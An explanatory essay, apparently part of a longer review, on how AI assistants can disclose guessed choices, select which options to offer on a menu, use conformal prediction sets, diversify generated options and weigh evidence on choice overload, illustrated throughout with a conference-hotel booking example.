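Pu and colleagues tested Sidecar with 16 people at a large technology company. Each person either made short videos or built small web tools in two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with Sidecar and one without. They spent 13% of their waiting time on other browser tabs with Sidecar, compared with 35% without it. Their median rating for considering alternatives they wouldn't have thought of rose from 4 to 6 out of 7 with Sidecar, and six people discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. Waits were about as long with Sidecar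 (72 seconds) as without it (76 seconds), but the median rating for mental demand doubled from 2.5 to 5. One participant described a loop in which each suggestion set off more thinking before they had dealt with the last.

Sidecar also includes a chat, so the benefits may not all come from the cards. The researchers also didn't measure whether the videos and tools turned out better, or whether people deferred less to the agent's choices.

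Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured deference. Their 48 participants each used data to answer two questions: whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, and what affects capuchin monkeys' chances of winning fights. Experts had specified several defensible ways to analyse each dataset, and the results ranged from positive to negative. For one question, participants saw only the analysis with the highest or lowest result. For the other, they saw three analyses or all nine, with the choices behind each. They stated their beliefs before and after seeing the analyses.

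The researchers measured how far people moved from their original belief towards a displayed result, as a fraction of the distance between the two. This measure, called weight of advice, is 0 if someone ignores the result and 1 if they adopt it. Showing alternatives lowered the weight people gave to extreme results by about 0.28, a standardised effect of −0.63. It also added 138 seconds of reviewing time, and participants rated the task 0.67 points more complex and the display 0.41 points harder to follow on nine-point scales. Two thirds of participants still preferred to see the alternatives.

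This is fairly good evidence that people rely too heavily on a single answer. The size of the effect is less informative, because the researchers deliberately chose the most extreme result for the single-answer condition, and a typical result would have misled people less. Seeing alternatives also doesn't guarantee good judgment. One participant picked the analysis closest to what they already believed.

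Waypoint shows choices earlier, in a plan that the user must approve before the agent writes any code. Felder and colleagues designed it after interviewing 10 software practitioners, six of whom admitted that they skimmed plans, limited their time on them or skipped past them. The researchers then had 16 developers plan two new features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with the planning mode built into Claude Code or Codex, two commercial coding agents.

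Developers spent an average of 18.0 minutes reviewing and revising with Waypoint, compared with 8.2 minutes without it. They made 83 requests with it and 54 without, and more of them concerned what the software should do or how to test it. They also rated their control higher, at 4.13 out of 5 compared with 3.25, and were more willing to let the agent proceed. But they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan, so Waypoint may have raised their confidence more than their understanding.

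Felder and colleagues also had agents carry out all 32 plans. The agents followed 31 of the 33 commitments that developers had added with Waypoint, compared with 11 of 18 added in the ordinary planning modes. The two sets of commitments differed, and most of the failures in the ordinary modes involved skipped tests or checks. All the finished programs passed the tests for the required behaviour, but so did 16 programs that agents wrote without a plan. Those tests did not cover most of what the developers gained from the review. For example, one developer asked for a display of how many days remained before the program permanently deleted a bookmark.

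Across these studies, showing people hidden choices led them to consider more and intervene more, but it took more time, mental effort or both. Whether the benefit justifies the extra time and effort depends on the task. Ten extra minutes is reasonable for a feature that a team will maintain for years, but far too long for a hotel room. A two-sentence note about the hotel takes only a few seconds to read, and the choice it reveals could affect three nights' sleep.

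The benefits may be smaller outside a laboratory, where people tire of repeated prompts and aren't paid to examine the choices. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely.

### Comparisons with asking first

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison with asking first. Aporia is a coding assistant that asks the programmer yes-or-no design questions before it writes code, such as whether to hide reviewers' identities from authors. It keeps the answers in an editable list and writes tests for each. Fourteen programmers spent 25 minutes on a task with Aporia and another 25 with Claude Code, which usually presents a written plan and asks only occasional questions. Both tools used the same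 underlying model.

Programmers made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code. When they later described from memory what their program did, 4.7% of the rules they gave were wrong with Aporia and 12.1% with Claude Code. One programmer believed that unrelated users could see nothing about a paper, but they could open the PDF. Workload ratings didn't differ significantly. Asking first also had problems. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions, and three had trouble steering Aporia towards a new goal partway through.

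This result favours asking questions over making choices that are easy to miss in a long plan, but disclosing those choices clearly might have worked as well. Kasibatla and colleagues evaluated the questions, the list and the tests together, so the list, which participants rated the most useful feature, could alone account for part of the improvement.

Other experiments did not include disclosure. *Is That Clear?* (2026) compared an assistant that asks clarifying questions with one that answers at once, with mistakes planted in some answers for participants to find. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), people using an assistant trained to clarify answered fewer questions, wrote longer replies and got better results, which is evidence about how to ask. The Sidecar and University of Washington studies compared disclosure with no disclosure, and Waypoint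 compared two ways of presenting a plan.

None of these studies uses the same request to compare asking a question, offering a menu, and delivering a finished result with its choices disclosed. For the hotel, such an experiment would need to record how many users ended up in a room they were happy with, how long they spent booking, and how many noticed a wrong booking before the cancellation deadline. Until then, the case for disclosing choices instead of asking depends mainly on how likely users are to notice a mistake and how easily they can reverse it.

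### Writing the message

A good disclosure should do the following:

- Say what the assistant has done, including whether it has spent any money.
- Name the open choice most likely to matter, and admit that the assistant guessed.
- Give the main alternatives, with the differences the user would care about.
- Explain how to change the choice, what that costs and by when.
- Mention anything else that depends on it.
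- Reach the user before the deadline, and before any step that the assistant can't undo.

For the conference hotel, a good message would be:

> I've booked the hotel next to the venue at £140 a night. You didn't say what matters most, so I guessed you'd want a short walk. There's a quieter one for the same price, 25 minutes away, and one for £80 that's an hour away by bus. If you reply "quiet" or "cheap", I'll switch. Switching is free until 6 pm tomorrow, so I'll wait until then to book your taxi.

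A bad one would be:

> Your hotel is booked! I made a few assumptions, so please review the details and let me know if you'd like any changes.

In the second message, the assistant admits to making assumptions but doesn't name them. The user would have to search for the quiet hotel themselves and wouldn't know that they could switch for free only until 6 pm tomorrow.

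## Choosing which options to put on the menu

Suppose the assistant has decided to offer the conference traveller a choice, but the card has room for only two hotels. Near and Quiet make a better pair than the two hotels with the highest expected values, Near (67) and Cheap (57), even though Quiet scores only 56.

A user picks only one hotel, so an option adds value only for users who prefer it to everything else on the menu. If the assistant shows Near and Quiet, users who care most about closeness or quiet get their ideal hotel, worth 100 to them. Users who care most about price settle for Near, worth 40. If the probabilities that a user cares most about closeness, quiet and price are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the pair has an expected value of 50 + 30 + 8 = 88. Near and Cheap are worth only 82, and Quiet and Cheap only 75. Cheap scores higher than Quiet on its own because users who care most about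 closeness like Cheap slightly more than Quiet. Once Near is on the menu, those users will pick it, so that preference no longer matters.

The 88 is the pair's expected utility of selection (EUS), the expected value to the user of the option they would pick. If users always pick the option they like best, the EUS of a menu S, with b and U as in the value-of-information formulas, is:

EUS(S) = Σ b(θ) × (max over x in S of U(θ,x))

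Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets*, also give a version for users who sometimes pick the wrong option. It multiplies the probability that the user picks each option by that option's expected value given that they picked it, then adds up the results:

EUS(S) = Σ over x in S of P(picks x) × EU(x | picks x)

They point out that picking the options with the highest individual scores gives the best menu if users choose from it at random, but not in general. In one of their examples, there are four laptops and two equally likely kinds of buyer, who care only about speed or only about battery life. Two of the laptops are moderately good at both and have the highest expected utilities, at 0.55 each, but a menu of those two is worth only 0.6. The other two are each excellent at one thing and poor at the other. Each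 has an expected utility of 0.525, but a menu of the two is worth 1.0.

A good menu is varied, but only in ways that matter to likely users. For example, a choice of three hotels that differ only in architecture doesn't help a user who cares only about noise.

### A menu is also a question

When a user picks a hotel, the assistant learns something about their wishes. It could use that information to book a different hotel, including one that wasn't on the menu. A set of options therefore has a value as a menu, where the user gets what they pick, and a value as a question, where the assistant hears the answer and then books whatever now looks best. These are the values for the three pairs, before deducting the burden of asking:

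| Pair shown | Value as a menu | Value as a question |
|---|---|---|
| Near and Quiet | 88 | 88 |
| Near and Cheap | 82 | 86 |
| Quiet and Cheap | 75 | 88 |

Quiet and Cheap are a poor pair of hotels to offer as the final options, but asking users which of the two they prefer is a good way to learn what they care about. Users who answer "Cheap" care about either closeness or price, and the assistant would then book Near, the best hotel for that group on average.

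Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that if users answer without error, the best menu of k options is also a best question of the form "which of these k do you prefer?". This is surprising because good products and revealing comparisons seem to be different things. Other sets can tie with the best menu as questions, as Quiet and Cheap do here.

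The proof takes four steps:

1. Take any set S and use it as a question. For each possible answer, find the hotel the assistant would book next, and collect those hotels in a new set, T(S).
2. T(S) is worth at least as much as a menu as S is as a question. A user choosing from T(S) can always take the hotel the assistant would have booked after their answer to S, and may find something they like more.
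3. Any set is worth at least as much as a question as it is as a menu, because the assistant can always book the option the user picked.
4. Let S* be the best menu, and suppose that some other set S is a better question than S*. By steps 2 and 3, T(S) would then be a better menu than S*, which is impossible.

The pair Near and Cheap illustrates the second step. Users who answer "Cheap" want either quiet or a low price, and the best booking for that group is Quiet. Replacing Cheap with Quiet gives the best pair.

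So an assistant doesn't need separate stages for learning about the user and making recommendations. It can show its best menu and, as *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) suggests, let the user decide when to stop.

Users sometimes tap the wrong button or misjudge what they would like. If they pick each inferior option with the same small probability, the best menu of up to k options is still the best question to ask. But adding an option can make a menu worse, because it gives users another way to choose wrongly. In a more realistic model, users make more mistakes between options of similar value. The best menu may then not be the best question, but Viappiani and Boutilier show that the shortfall is small. With two options, it is at most a difference in utility that users would judge correctly only 57% of the time. In one of their examples with very error-prone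 users, the best menu was worth 0.555, and the best question, which used a different pair, was worth 0.570.

They also prove a version for assistants that have no probabilities. Such an assistant can choose the menu with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the most that any possible user would lose by not getting their ideal hotel. In the hotel example this favours Quiet and Cheap. A user who cares about closeness loses 50 by settling for Cheap, whereas each other pair leaves some user 60 worse off. But leaving out the hotel that half of users want seems a poor choice if the probabilities are even roughly right, so worst-case regret makes more sense when the assistant has almost no idea what the user wants.

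### Building the menu one option at a time

The assistant can check every pair when there are three hotels, but with hundreds there are very many sets to check, so Viappiani and Boutilier suggest a greedy algorithm. It starts with the best single guess, then repeatedly adds whichever option raises the EUS most. In the hotel example, it starts with Near, adds Quiet for a gain of 21 (Cheap would add only 15), and then adds Cheap for a gain of 12.

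The gains shrink because each new option helps only users whom the menu doesn't already serve well. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, and it guarantees that a greedy menu of k options has at least 1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k of the best possible EUS when users answer without error. The bound is 75% for two options and falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as the menu grows. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) relies on the same guarantee to choose sets of suggested actions for people who want to change an automated decision.

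For two hotels, the guarantee is only an EUS of at least 66, which is less than the 67 from simply booking Near. The algorithm can also miss the best menu. In the laptop example, it starts with one of the moderate laptops and ends up with a pair worth 0.8, while the two specialised laptops would have been worth 1.0. But it is fast. Viappiani and Boutilier report that in a test with 506 products, the greedy algorithm took less than a second, while finding the best menu would take two days and finding the best question directly would take two weeks. Repeatedly replacing a starting set S with T(S) was even faster.

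### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes that each user has a fixed utility function, which their choices reveal. Viappiani and Boutilier call this assumption a convenience and acknowledge that people often construct their preferences while deciding. *Beyond expert users* (2026) builds a shopping test around users who do this, and reports that current agents leave users' preferences underdeveloped. A traveller may not care about having a kitchen until they see a hotel room with one. An assistant might therefore include an option that could bring out a new preference, even if the current probabilities give it little value. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (2011) describes such a method, intended mainly for people who don't know a market well and aren't spending much.

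Another assumption is that the assistant looks only one step ahead, comparing sets of options by how good the next booking would be. If it can ask several questions, the best first question may do little to improve the booking by itself. For example, learning that a traveller will drive may not change the booking until the assistant also learns whether they would pay for parking.

The assistant also has to know which options exist. A booking site has a list of hotels with available rooms, but an assistant suggesting names for a company has to invent its candidates.

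### Asking more or showing more

Cao and Hu (2026) look more than one step ahead in *A Solicit-Then-Suggest Model of Agentic Purchasing*. In their model, a shopping agent asks m questions and then shows k products. The customer's ideal product is a point in a space with d dimensions, one for each aspect of their preferences, and the loss grows with the distance between that point and the product they choose.

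In this model, offering more products makes up for asking fewer questions, but questions are usually far more effective. The expected loss falls roughly as 1/m with the number of questions, m, and as k^(−2/d) with the number of products, k, where d is the number of preference dimensions. Halving the loss therefore takes about twice as many questions or 2^(d/2) times as many products. That is twice as many products for two dimensions and 32 times as many for ten, because the products have to cover every combination of preferences.

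The best selection divides the user's possible wishes into groups and includes the product that serves each group best. If the agent will show only one product, it should ask about the dimension it is most uncertain about, until it is about equally uncertain about all of them. If it will show several, it can ask less about the differences its products already cover. An assistant that plans to offer both Near and Quiet doesn't need to ask about noise, and could instead ask whether the traveller needs step-free access.

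The exact rates depend on Cao and Hu's assumption that wishes follow a bell curve in each dimension, though questions and products are still substitutes without it. The model also assumes that questions are well designed and get useful answers, but people can't always give useful answers about their preferences.

### Sets that contain the right answer with a chosen probability

To compute the EUS, an assistant needs probabilities and utilities, but language models are often overconfident in their probabilities. Conformal prediction avoids part of this problem by producing a set of options that contains the right one with a probability the developer chooses, even if the model's confidence scores are badly off.

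Suppose a developer wants sets of options that contain the right hotel 90% of the time, and has 99 past requests with known right answers. The model scores every option in each request, and the developer takes the 90th highest of the 99 scores it gave to the right hotels. If that score is 0.25, the assistant offers every option scoring at least 0.25 in future requests. With scores of 0.5 for Near, 0.3 for Quiet and 0.2 for Cheap, it would offer Near and Quiet. A target of 95% would lower the threshold and might add Cheap. The threshold is also lower for an overconfident model, because it will have given low scores to some of the right hotels.

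The method works only if future requests resemble the past ones. The 90% is also an average over all requests, so the sets could contain the right hotel 98% of the time for ordinary trips and far less often for unusual ones.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask. In one example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when the counter has two bowls, one of them metal. The system, KnowNo, has a language model write four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score. KnowNo scores letters instead of whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

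The robot acts if only one option passes the threshold, and otherwise asks a person to choose among the options that pass. Ren and colleagues calibrated the threshold on 400 scenarios. They prove that the robot will complete at least the chosen proportion of tasks if new scenarios resemble the calibration scenarios and people always give the right answer. For tasks with several steps, they calibrate on the lowest score that the right action receives at any step. KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

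Like a simple confidence threshold, KnowNo's rule for asking ignores how much harm a mistake would do. It treats microwaving the metal bowl, which could start a fire, the same as choosing a bowl of the wrong colour. Because option E ("an option not listed here") can be the right answer, a system could also reach its target success rate by including E very often and leaving the person to do the planning.

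For the same reason, a conformal set may not be the best menu. Suppose users who care about quiet valued Near at 95 instead of 30, almost as much as Quiet. Near and Cheap would then be worth 98.5 as a pair, while Near and Quiet would still be worth 88. The conformal set would still be Near and Quiet, because it depends only on how likely each option is to be the right one.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether conformal sets help people. In a preregistered randomised trial, participants identified objects photographed from awkward angles, labelled the emotion in Reddit comments, or said what kind of thing a name referred to. Some had no help, some saw a model's three most likely answers, and others saw a conformal set, which contained the right answer about as often as the three answers did but had only 1.7 to 2.5 options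 on average. On all three tasks, people shown conformal sets were more accurate than those shown three answers, but they weren't always faster than people with no help.

Conformal sets vary in size, which shows people when the model is unsure, and Cresswell and colleagues credit the improvement to this. Having fewer wrong answers to consider could also explain some of it. The tasks suited the method, since each had one right answer and all mistakes were equally bad. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) are more doubtful about the method's value, because a guarantee that the set contains the right answer may have little to do with the decision maker's goal. Their objection applies strongly to hotels, where the second-best choice may be nearly as good as the best, or much worse.

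A developer could combine the two methods, using a conformal set to remove unlikely options and the EUS to choose among the rest. The threshold would need to be generous enough to keep options that a minority of users would value highly.

### Options that a language model writes

If an assistant writes its own options, they may be nearly the same, for example because it draws each one separately. Suppose it fills a two-hotel menu with two independent guesses, each of which is Near half the time, Quiet 30% of the time and Cheap 20%. It will pick the same hotel twice in 38% of cases, and the average menu will be worth about 76 instead of 88.

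Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, describe independent draws of this kind as a generative AI system's default behavior. In their mathematical model, the assistant does better if it gives extra weight to what the user said. When it shows only one option, it should recommend the product that best fits the user's message rather than a random draw from everything the user might want. It needs less of this extra weight as the menu gets longer.

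Language models also repeat themselves more than they would if they accurately estimated what users want. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity in meaning above 0.8, where identical texts score 1. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, and two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Combining options from several models may therefore not add much variety.

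*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores exaggerate the problem, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a style. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so about two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after allowing for shared topic and style. There was also no human comparison, and people asked for a metaphor about time might often choose a river too.

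Counting ideas is more useful than measuring similarity when choosing options for a menu. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. Two answers picked at random would both use a river about 65% of the time. But the models also produced many rarer comparisons, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier.

Most of that variety came from answers that listed several metaphors. There were 132 of these among the 750 answers, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in them. An assistant will therefore probably get a more varied menu by writing all the options in one response than by running the model several times. A likely reason is that a model writing the third item on a list can take account of the first two.

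Changing the prompt helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to think of the metaphor most models would produce and then choose a different approach. They also asked for the work of a poet known for startling imagery. Among the answers they could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that increase could have been due to chance.

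Another technique is verbalized sampling, in which a developer asks the model for several answers and a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee with their probabilities (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The same guide attributes models' lack of variety partly to the people who rate answers during training, who tend to prefer familiar text. However, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling does about as well as asking for all the answers at once, or slightly worse. When GPT-4o listed 20 answers to simple questions, it covered 67% of the possible answers with the plain request and 62% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. The benefit may therefore come mostly from requesting a list. The probabilities could still help estimate the EUS, but only if they are reasonably accurate.

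Once the assistant has a list of candidates, choosing by EUS removes duplicates. A second hotel just like Near adds nothing to the menu's value and gives the user more to read. The assistant still has to recognise that the two are alike, which is harder if one hotel appears under two names or if two essay plans contain the same argument in different words.

A language model may also suggest a hotel that has closed, has no rooms or never existed. Suppose the assistant offers Near and Quiet, but Quiet is full. A user who picks Quiet then has to settle for Cheap, which is worth 40 to them, so the menu's value drops from 88 to 70, not counting the wasted time. A menu of Near and Cheap would have been worth 82. The assistant should take its options from a live search and, just before showing the menu, check that each one is available.

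Adding imaginary options to learn about the user's tastes has no advantage either, at least when users answer without error. The second step of the proof also applies to imaginary hotels. The assistant can replace each one with the real hotel it would book if the user chose that option, and the resulting question is at least as good.

### When the right option is missing

An assistant can also leave out the option the user wants, either because the menu is short or because the assistant didn't come up with that option. If it shows only Near and Quiet, a user who cares most about price has to choose between two hotels they don't want. They will probably take Near, and the assistant may wrongly conclude that they like to be close to the venue. In the example, 29% of the people who pick Near from this menu care most about price.

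A "none of these" button lets those users refuse, and the assistant can infer that anyone who rejects both Near and Quiet probably wants Cheap. As before, an interruption subtracts 8 and each option subtracts 5. Suppose that reading the button takes no effort and that pressing it leads to one more exchange, which subtracts another 8. Showing Near and Quiet with the button is then worth 100 − 18 − 0.2 × 8 = 80.4, compared with 77 for showing all three hotels and 70 for showing the pair without the button.

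This depends on people pressing the button when they should. If more than about a third of users who care about price settle for Near, showing all three hotels is better. Some will settle because they don't know a cheaper hotel exists, so a button labelled "show me something cheaper" might work better than "none of these".

A free-text box lets users who are willing to type explain what was wrong with the options, which a "none of these" button can't do. They might write that they need a kitchen, or that they are no longer going to the conference, which the assistant wouldn't have learned from any list of hotels. KnowNo similarly has the person tell the robot what to do instead if E is the right answer.

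A text box is less useful to people who don't know what other options exist. Few of the novice analysts in the University of Washington study could name an alternative analysis when asked, and travellers in an unfamiliar city may have the same difficulty with hotels. A traveller who is offered only Near and Cheap may assume that every hotel in the city is noisy, and pick one without mentioning that they sleep badly.

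## Deciding how many options to show and how often to ask

A longer menu is less likely to leave out the hotel the user wants. Adding Cheap to a menu of Near and Quiet raises its value by 12, from 88 to 100, while the effort of reading about one more hotel takes away 5. On those figures the assistant should show all three. But the calculation assumes that people choose as well from three hotels as from two. Psychologists have argued for more than twenty years about whether extra options make people choose worse, feel less satisfied or give up choosing altogether, an effect they call choice overload.

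### The jam study and two meta-analyses

In the best-known experiment, published in 2000, Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams in an upscale grocery store and gave everyone who came over a coupon for $1 off. About 60% of passers-by stopped at the large display and 40% at the small one. But only 3% of those who stopped at the large display bought a jam, compared with 30% at the small one. As a share of all passers-by, that is roughly 2% against 12%.

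They also had people choose from 6 or 30 chocolates. People with 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it harder and more frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 among people with 6. Only 12% of the people with 30 took a box of chocolates instead of money as payment, compared with 48% of those with 6.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing these results. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) describes a repeat of the jam study in a German supermarket. It had 504 participants, about twice as many as the original, and found no harm from the larger display. Attempts to reproduce the effect with chocolates and jelly beans also failed. The paper also combines 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12),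 where a positive number means overload. Published studies reported more overload than unpublished ones, and older studies more than newer ones, which suggests that striking early results were easier to publish.

Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, came to a different conclusion after combining 99 observations from 7,202 people. They found that overload is more likely when the set of options is complex, the decision task is difficult, people are unsure of their preferences, or they want to make as little effort as possible. Once they took these factors into account, the overall effect of having more options was significant.

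### How both can be right

An average effect near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. One experiment in the 2010 analysis compared 4 chocolates with 16. The larger set was worse for people with no clear idea of their ideal chocolate (an effect of 0.72) and better for people who had one (−0.36). If two thirds of a sample had a clear idea, the average would be exactly zero.

Scheibehenne and colleagues also found in their 2010 analysis that people with expertise or firm preferences benefit from more options. But they found no other condition that reliably produced overload, so the two analyses differ on how well overload can be predicted.

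Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, offer an explanation that fits both sets of results. Suppose satisfaction rises with the number of options up to a turning point, then falls. If the turning point is 6 hotels for someone new to a city and 20 for a monthly visitor, going from 2 hotels to 4 makes both more satisfied, and going from 40 to 60 makes both less satisfied. Going from 6 to 16 makes the newcomer less satisfied but the monthly visitor more satisfied. Experiments should therefore disagree most when they compare numbers of options in the middle of the range.

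If the turning point were fixed and conditions changed only how steeply satisfaction rises and falls, experiments should disagree most at the extremes. If there were no turning point, disagreement shouldn't peak in the middle either. Zhang and Xu found that peak in the published results, and they take it as strong evidence that overload exists. Their argument is indirect because it compares experiments on different products and people, and it doesn't locate the turning point for hotels or anything else. But differences in the turning point may explain why Scheibehenne and colleagues found no relationship between overload and the size of the larger set, since pooling people with different turning points would make the rise and fall in satisfaction harder to detect.

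Overload can also occur without reducing sales. Suppose each shopper has a 10% chance of liking any given jam enough to buy it. Then 47% of shoppers will find a jam they like among 6, and 92% will find one among 24. If the two displays sell equally well, about half the shoppers who could have found a jam they liked at the larger display must have given up or missed it. So a replication that finds no drop in purchases is weaker evidence against overload than it seems.

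For an assistant, the size of the sets studied is a bigger limitation than any of these disputes. The small sets in the 2010 analysis averaged 7 options and the large ones 34. Most chat menus have fewer options than the small sets, so the jam study is poor evidence for showing two hotels instead of three.

### What the assistant can change

The assistant has more control over complexity than over Chernev and colleagues' other three factors, because it picks the options and decides how much to say about each. The 2010 analysis includes two experiments that varied the amount of description. Offering 30 pencils instead of 6 made little difference when each was described by one feature (−0.12), but caused heavy overload when each was described by six features (0.81). For MP3 players, the effect was −0.28 with four features and 0.54 with nine. These were small experiments, but they suggest that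 three hotels with a price, a distance and a noise level could be easier to choose from than two hotels with a dozen facts each.

The difficulty of choosing also depends on how the options differ. Shubatt and Yang (2024) propose that two options are easier to compare when they are similar feature by feature, or when one is close to being better in every respect. A measure based on this idea predicted people's errors and inconsistency in their data on products with several features, lotteries, and payments at different times. Selecting hotels by the expected utility of selection can therefore make the choice harder, because it favours hotels that are each excellent at something different, which creates sharp trade-offs. The assistant can reduce this difficulty by choosing options that are otherwise alike. If Near and Quiet cost about the same and both include breakfast, the user only has to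 weigh the walk against the noise.

The assistant can also sometimes make choosing easier by giving the user more time. In one experiment with chocolates, a larger set had almost no effect on people who could take their time (0.08) and a very large effect on people in a hurry (1.21). Each group had only 21 people, so the second figure is probably too high. Still, a free hold on the rooms would let the user compare them after a meeting instead of during it.

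The assistant can estimate from past trips how well users know their own preferences, and offer a longer menu to someone who has stayed in the city before. The user's goal is harder to infer. In an experiment with jelly beans, a larger set was worse for people who picked a product before deciding whether to buy it, but not for people who decided to buy first. A traveller who has asked for a booking has already decided to buy. But someone who hands the job to an assistant is probably trying to save effort, which makes overload more likely in Chernev and colleagues' analysis.

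### Two hotels or three

Overload can be added to the hotel example by supposing that users sometimes stop comparing and pick at random. A random pick is worth 61.5 on average from Near and Quiet, and 60 from all three hotels. Suppose this happens 5% of the time with two hotels and 25% of the time with three. After subtracting 8 for the interruption and 5 for each hotel, the menus are worth:

- Two hotels: 0.95 × 88 + 0.05 × 61.5 − 18 = 68.7
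- Three hotels: 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 60 − 23 = 67.0

Without random picks, showing two hotels was worth 70 and showing three was worth 77. With random picks, showing two is better than showing three, which is worth 67, the same as booking Near without asking.

This result requires a steep rise in random picking. If users pick at random 5% of the time when shown two hotels, showing three is still better until they pick at random about 21% of the time with three. If the rate is the same for both menus, showing three is better until more than half of all picks are random, and long before then the assistant would do better to book Near without asking. A user's carelessness is therefore a reason to ask less, but it is a reason to shorten the menu only if the extra option makes the user more careless.

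Adding a third hotel to a short, clear menu seems unlikely to cause a jump from 5% to 25%. The economist Enke did find large effects of complexity in a study covering one million choices between lotteries, where complexity explained more of people's estimated errors than the closeness of the options' values did. But those lotteries varied in how hard they were to understand, and a third hotel with a one-line description adds much less to think about. The jump is easier to believe when the options are three long paragraphs read on a phone.

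The assistant can apply the same test to a fourth hotel. If some users would value it 60 points more than the best of the other three, showing it makes up for the 5 points lost to reading only when those users are more than about 8% of the total. The share has to be higher if the longer menu causes more mistakes.

### Evidence from search and shopping

In 2020, Zamani and colleagues described how Microsoft's Bing showed a clarifying question above some search results, with up to five clickable answers. People could ignore the question and read the results, so it didn't delay them. An assistant can do the same with requests that take little time or money to fulfil, by answering for the most likely meaning and adding buttons for the others, but it can't do this when booking a non-refundable room.

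The fewer options an assistant shows, the more questions it may need to ask first. *Learning to Ask* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a shopping search for insoles in which the product the user wants initially ranks 2,251st. It rises to 522nd after a question about price, 53rd after quality, 34th after brand and 3rd after size. A shop that displays 60 products needs only the first two answers to include it. An assistant that displays three needs all four, so a user who gives up after the third question would not see the right insoles.

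The example shows how much a user's answers could help, but real shoppers' answers would be less helpful. The answers in the example come from words the system extracted from reviews, so the user asks for an "outstanding" price and "real" quality. A person who said that to a hotel assistant would have told it almost nothing. Before asking a series of questions, the assistant should therefore consider whether the user is likely to answer them all, and whether it will have anything useful to show if they don't.

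A short menu can also lead people to look elsewhere for more options. In *Improving Comparison Shopping Agents' Competence through Selective Price Disclosure*, Hajaj, Hazon and Sarne (2016) showed people a list of prices for a mouse, printer, monitor or camera. Participants could keep a bonus of a few cents, or give it up to see more prices and receive the saving if one was lower. The lists had between 5 and 50 prices, but each product's lowest price and price distribution were the same across lists.

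For all four products, significantly more people stopped searching after seeing 30 prices than after seeing 10, although a perfectly rational shopper would have ignored the length of the list. Longer lists probably reassured people that they had seen most of the market. For two of the products, though, the share who stopped was lower at 40 prices than at 30.

This doesn't contradict the research on overload. The best price is at the top of a sorted list, so 20 more prices don't make the choice harder the way 20 more hotels would. But a traveller who sees only two hotels might wonder what else is available and open a booking site, which the assistant was meant to make unnecessary. The assistant could say "I compared 40 hotels, and these two fit best", if that is true, and add a button for seeing more. That might reassure the traveller as a long list would, with less to read, though Hajaj and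 colleagues didn't test it.

### Grouping questions

A trip may raise several questions, such as ones about the hotel and the flight. Suppose each interruption takes 8 units of the user's effort and reading each question takes 5. Asking two questions together then takes 18 units, and asking them separately takes 26. Asking separately takes less effort on average only if the first answer makes the second question unnecessary more than about 62% of the time. If most users are staying with friends, the assistant should ask "Do you need a hotel?" before "Which of these hotels?", but it can ask about the hotel and the flight in one message.

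Grouping questions has limits, because a message with six of them starts to resemble the form the user was trying to avoid. Developers may also find it hard to control the number of questions through instructions. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) studied a career-reflection agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. One version was instructed to ask one question at a time, yet 39% of its messages required two or more distinct answers. Newer models may follow such an instruction better, but a developer can easily check by counting the questions in each message before sending it.

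### Asking again when the user hesitates

Nepal and colleagues mainly wanted to explain a disappointing trial. Young adults spent four days choosing a career goal, an obstacle to tackle and steps to take. The researchers randomly assigned them either to talk with the agent or to answer nearly identical questions in a written survey. In the larger of the trial's two studies, people who used the agent ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful.

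To find out why, Nepal and colleagues coded all 17,930 messages from the agent's conversations, using language models checked against human coders. They counted how often the agent asked someone to settle on a goal, obstacle, strategy or step, which was about ten times per person in the larger study. This usually went smoothly. Decisions the agent asked for sounded about as certain as those people volunteered, at 4.31 and 4.35 on a five-point scale.

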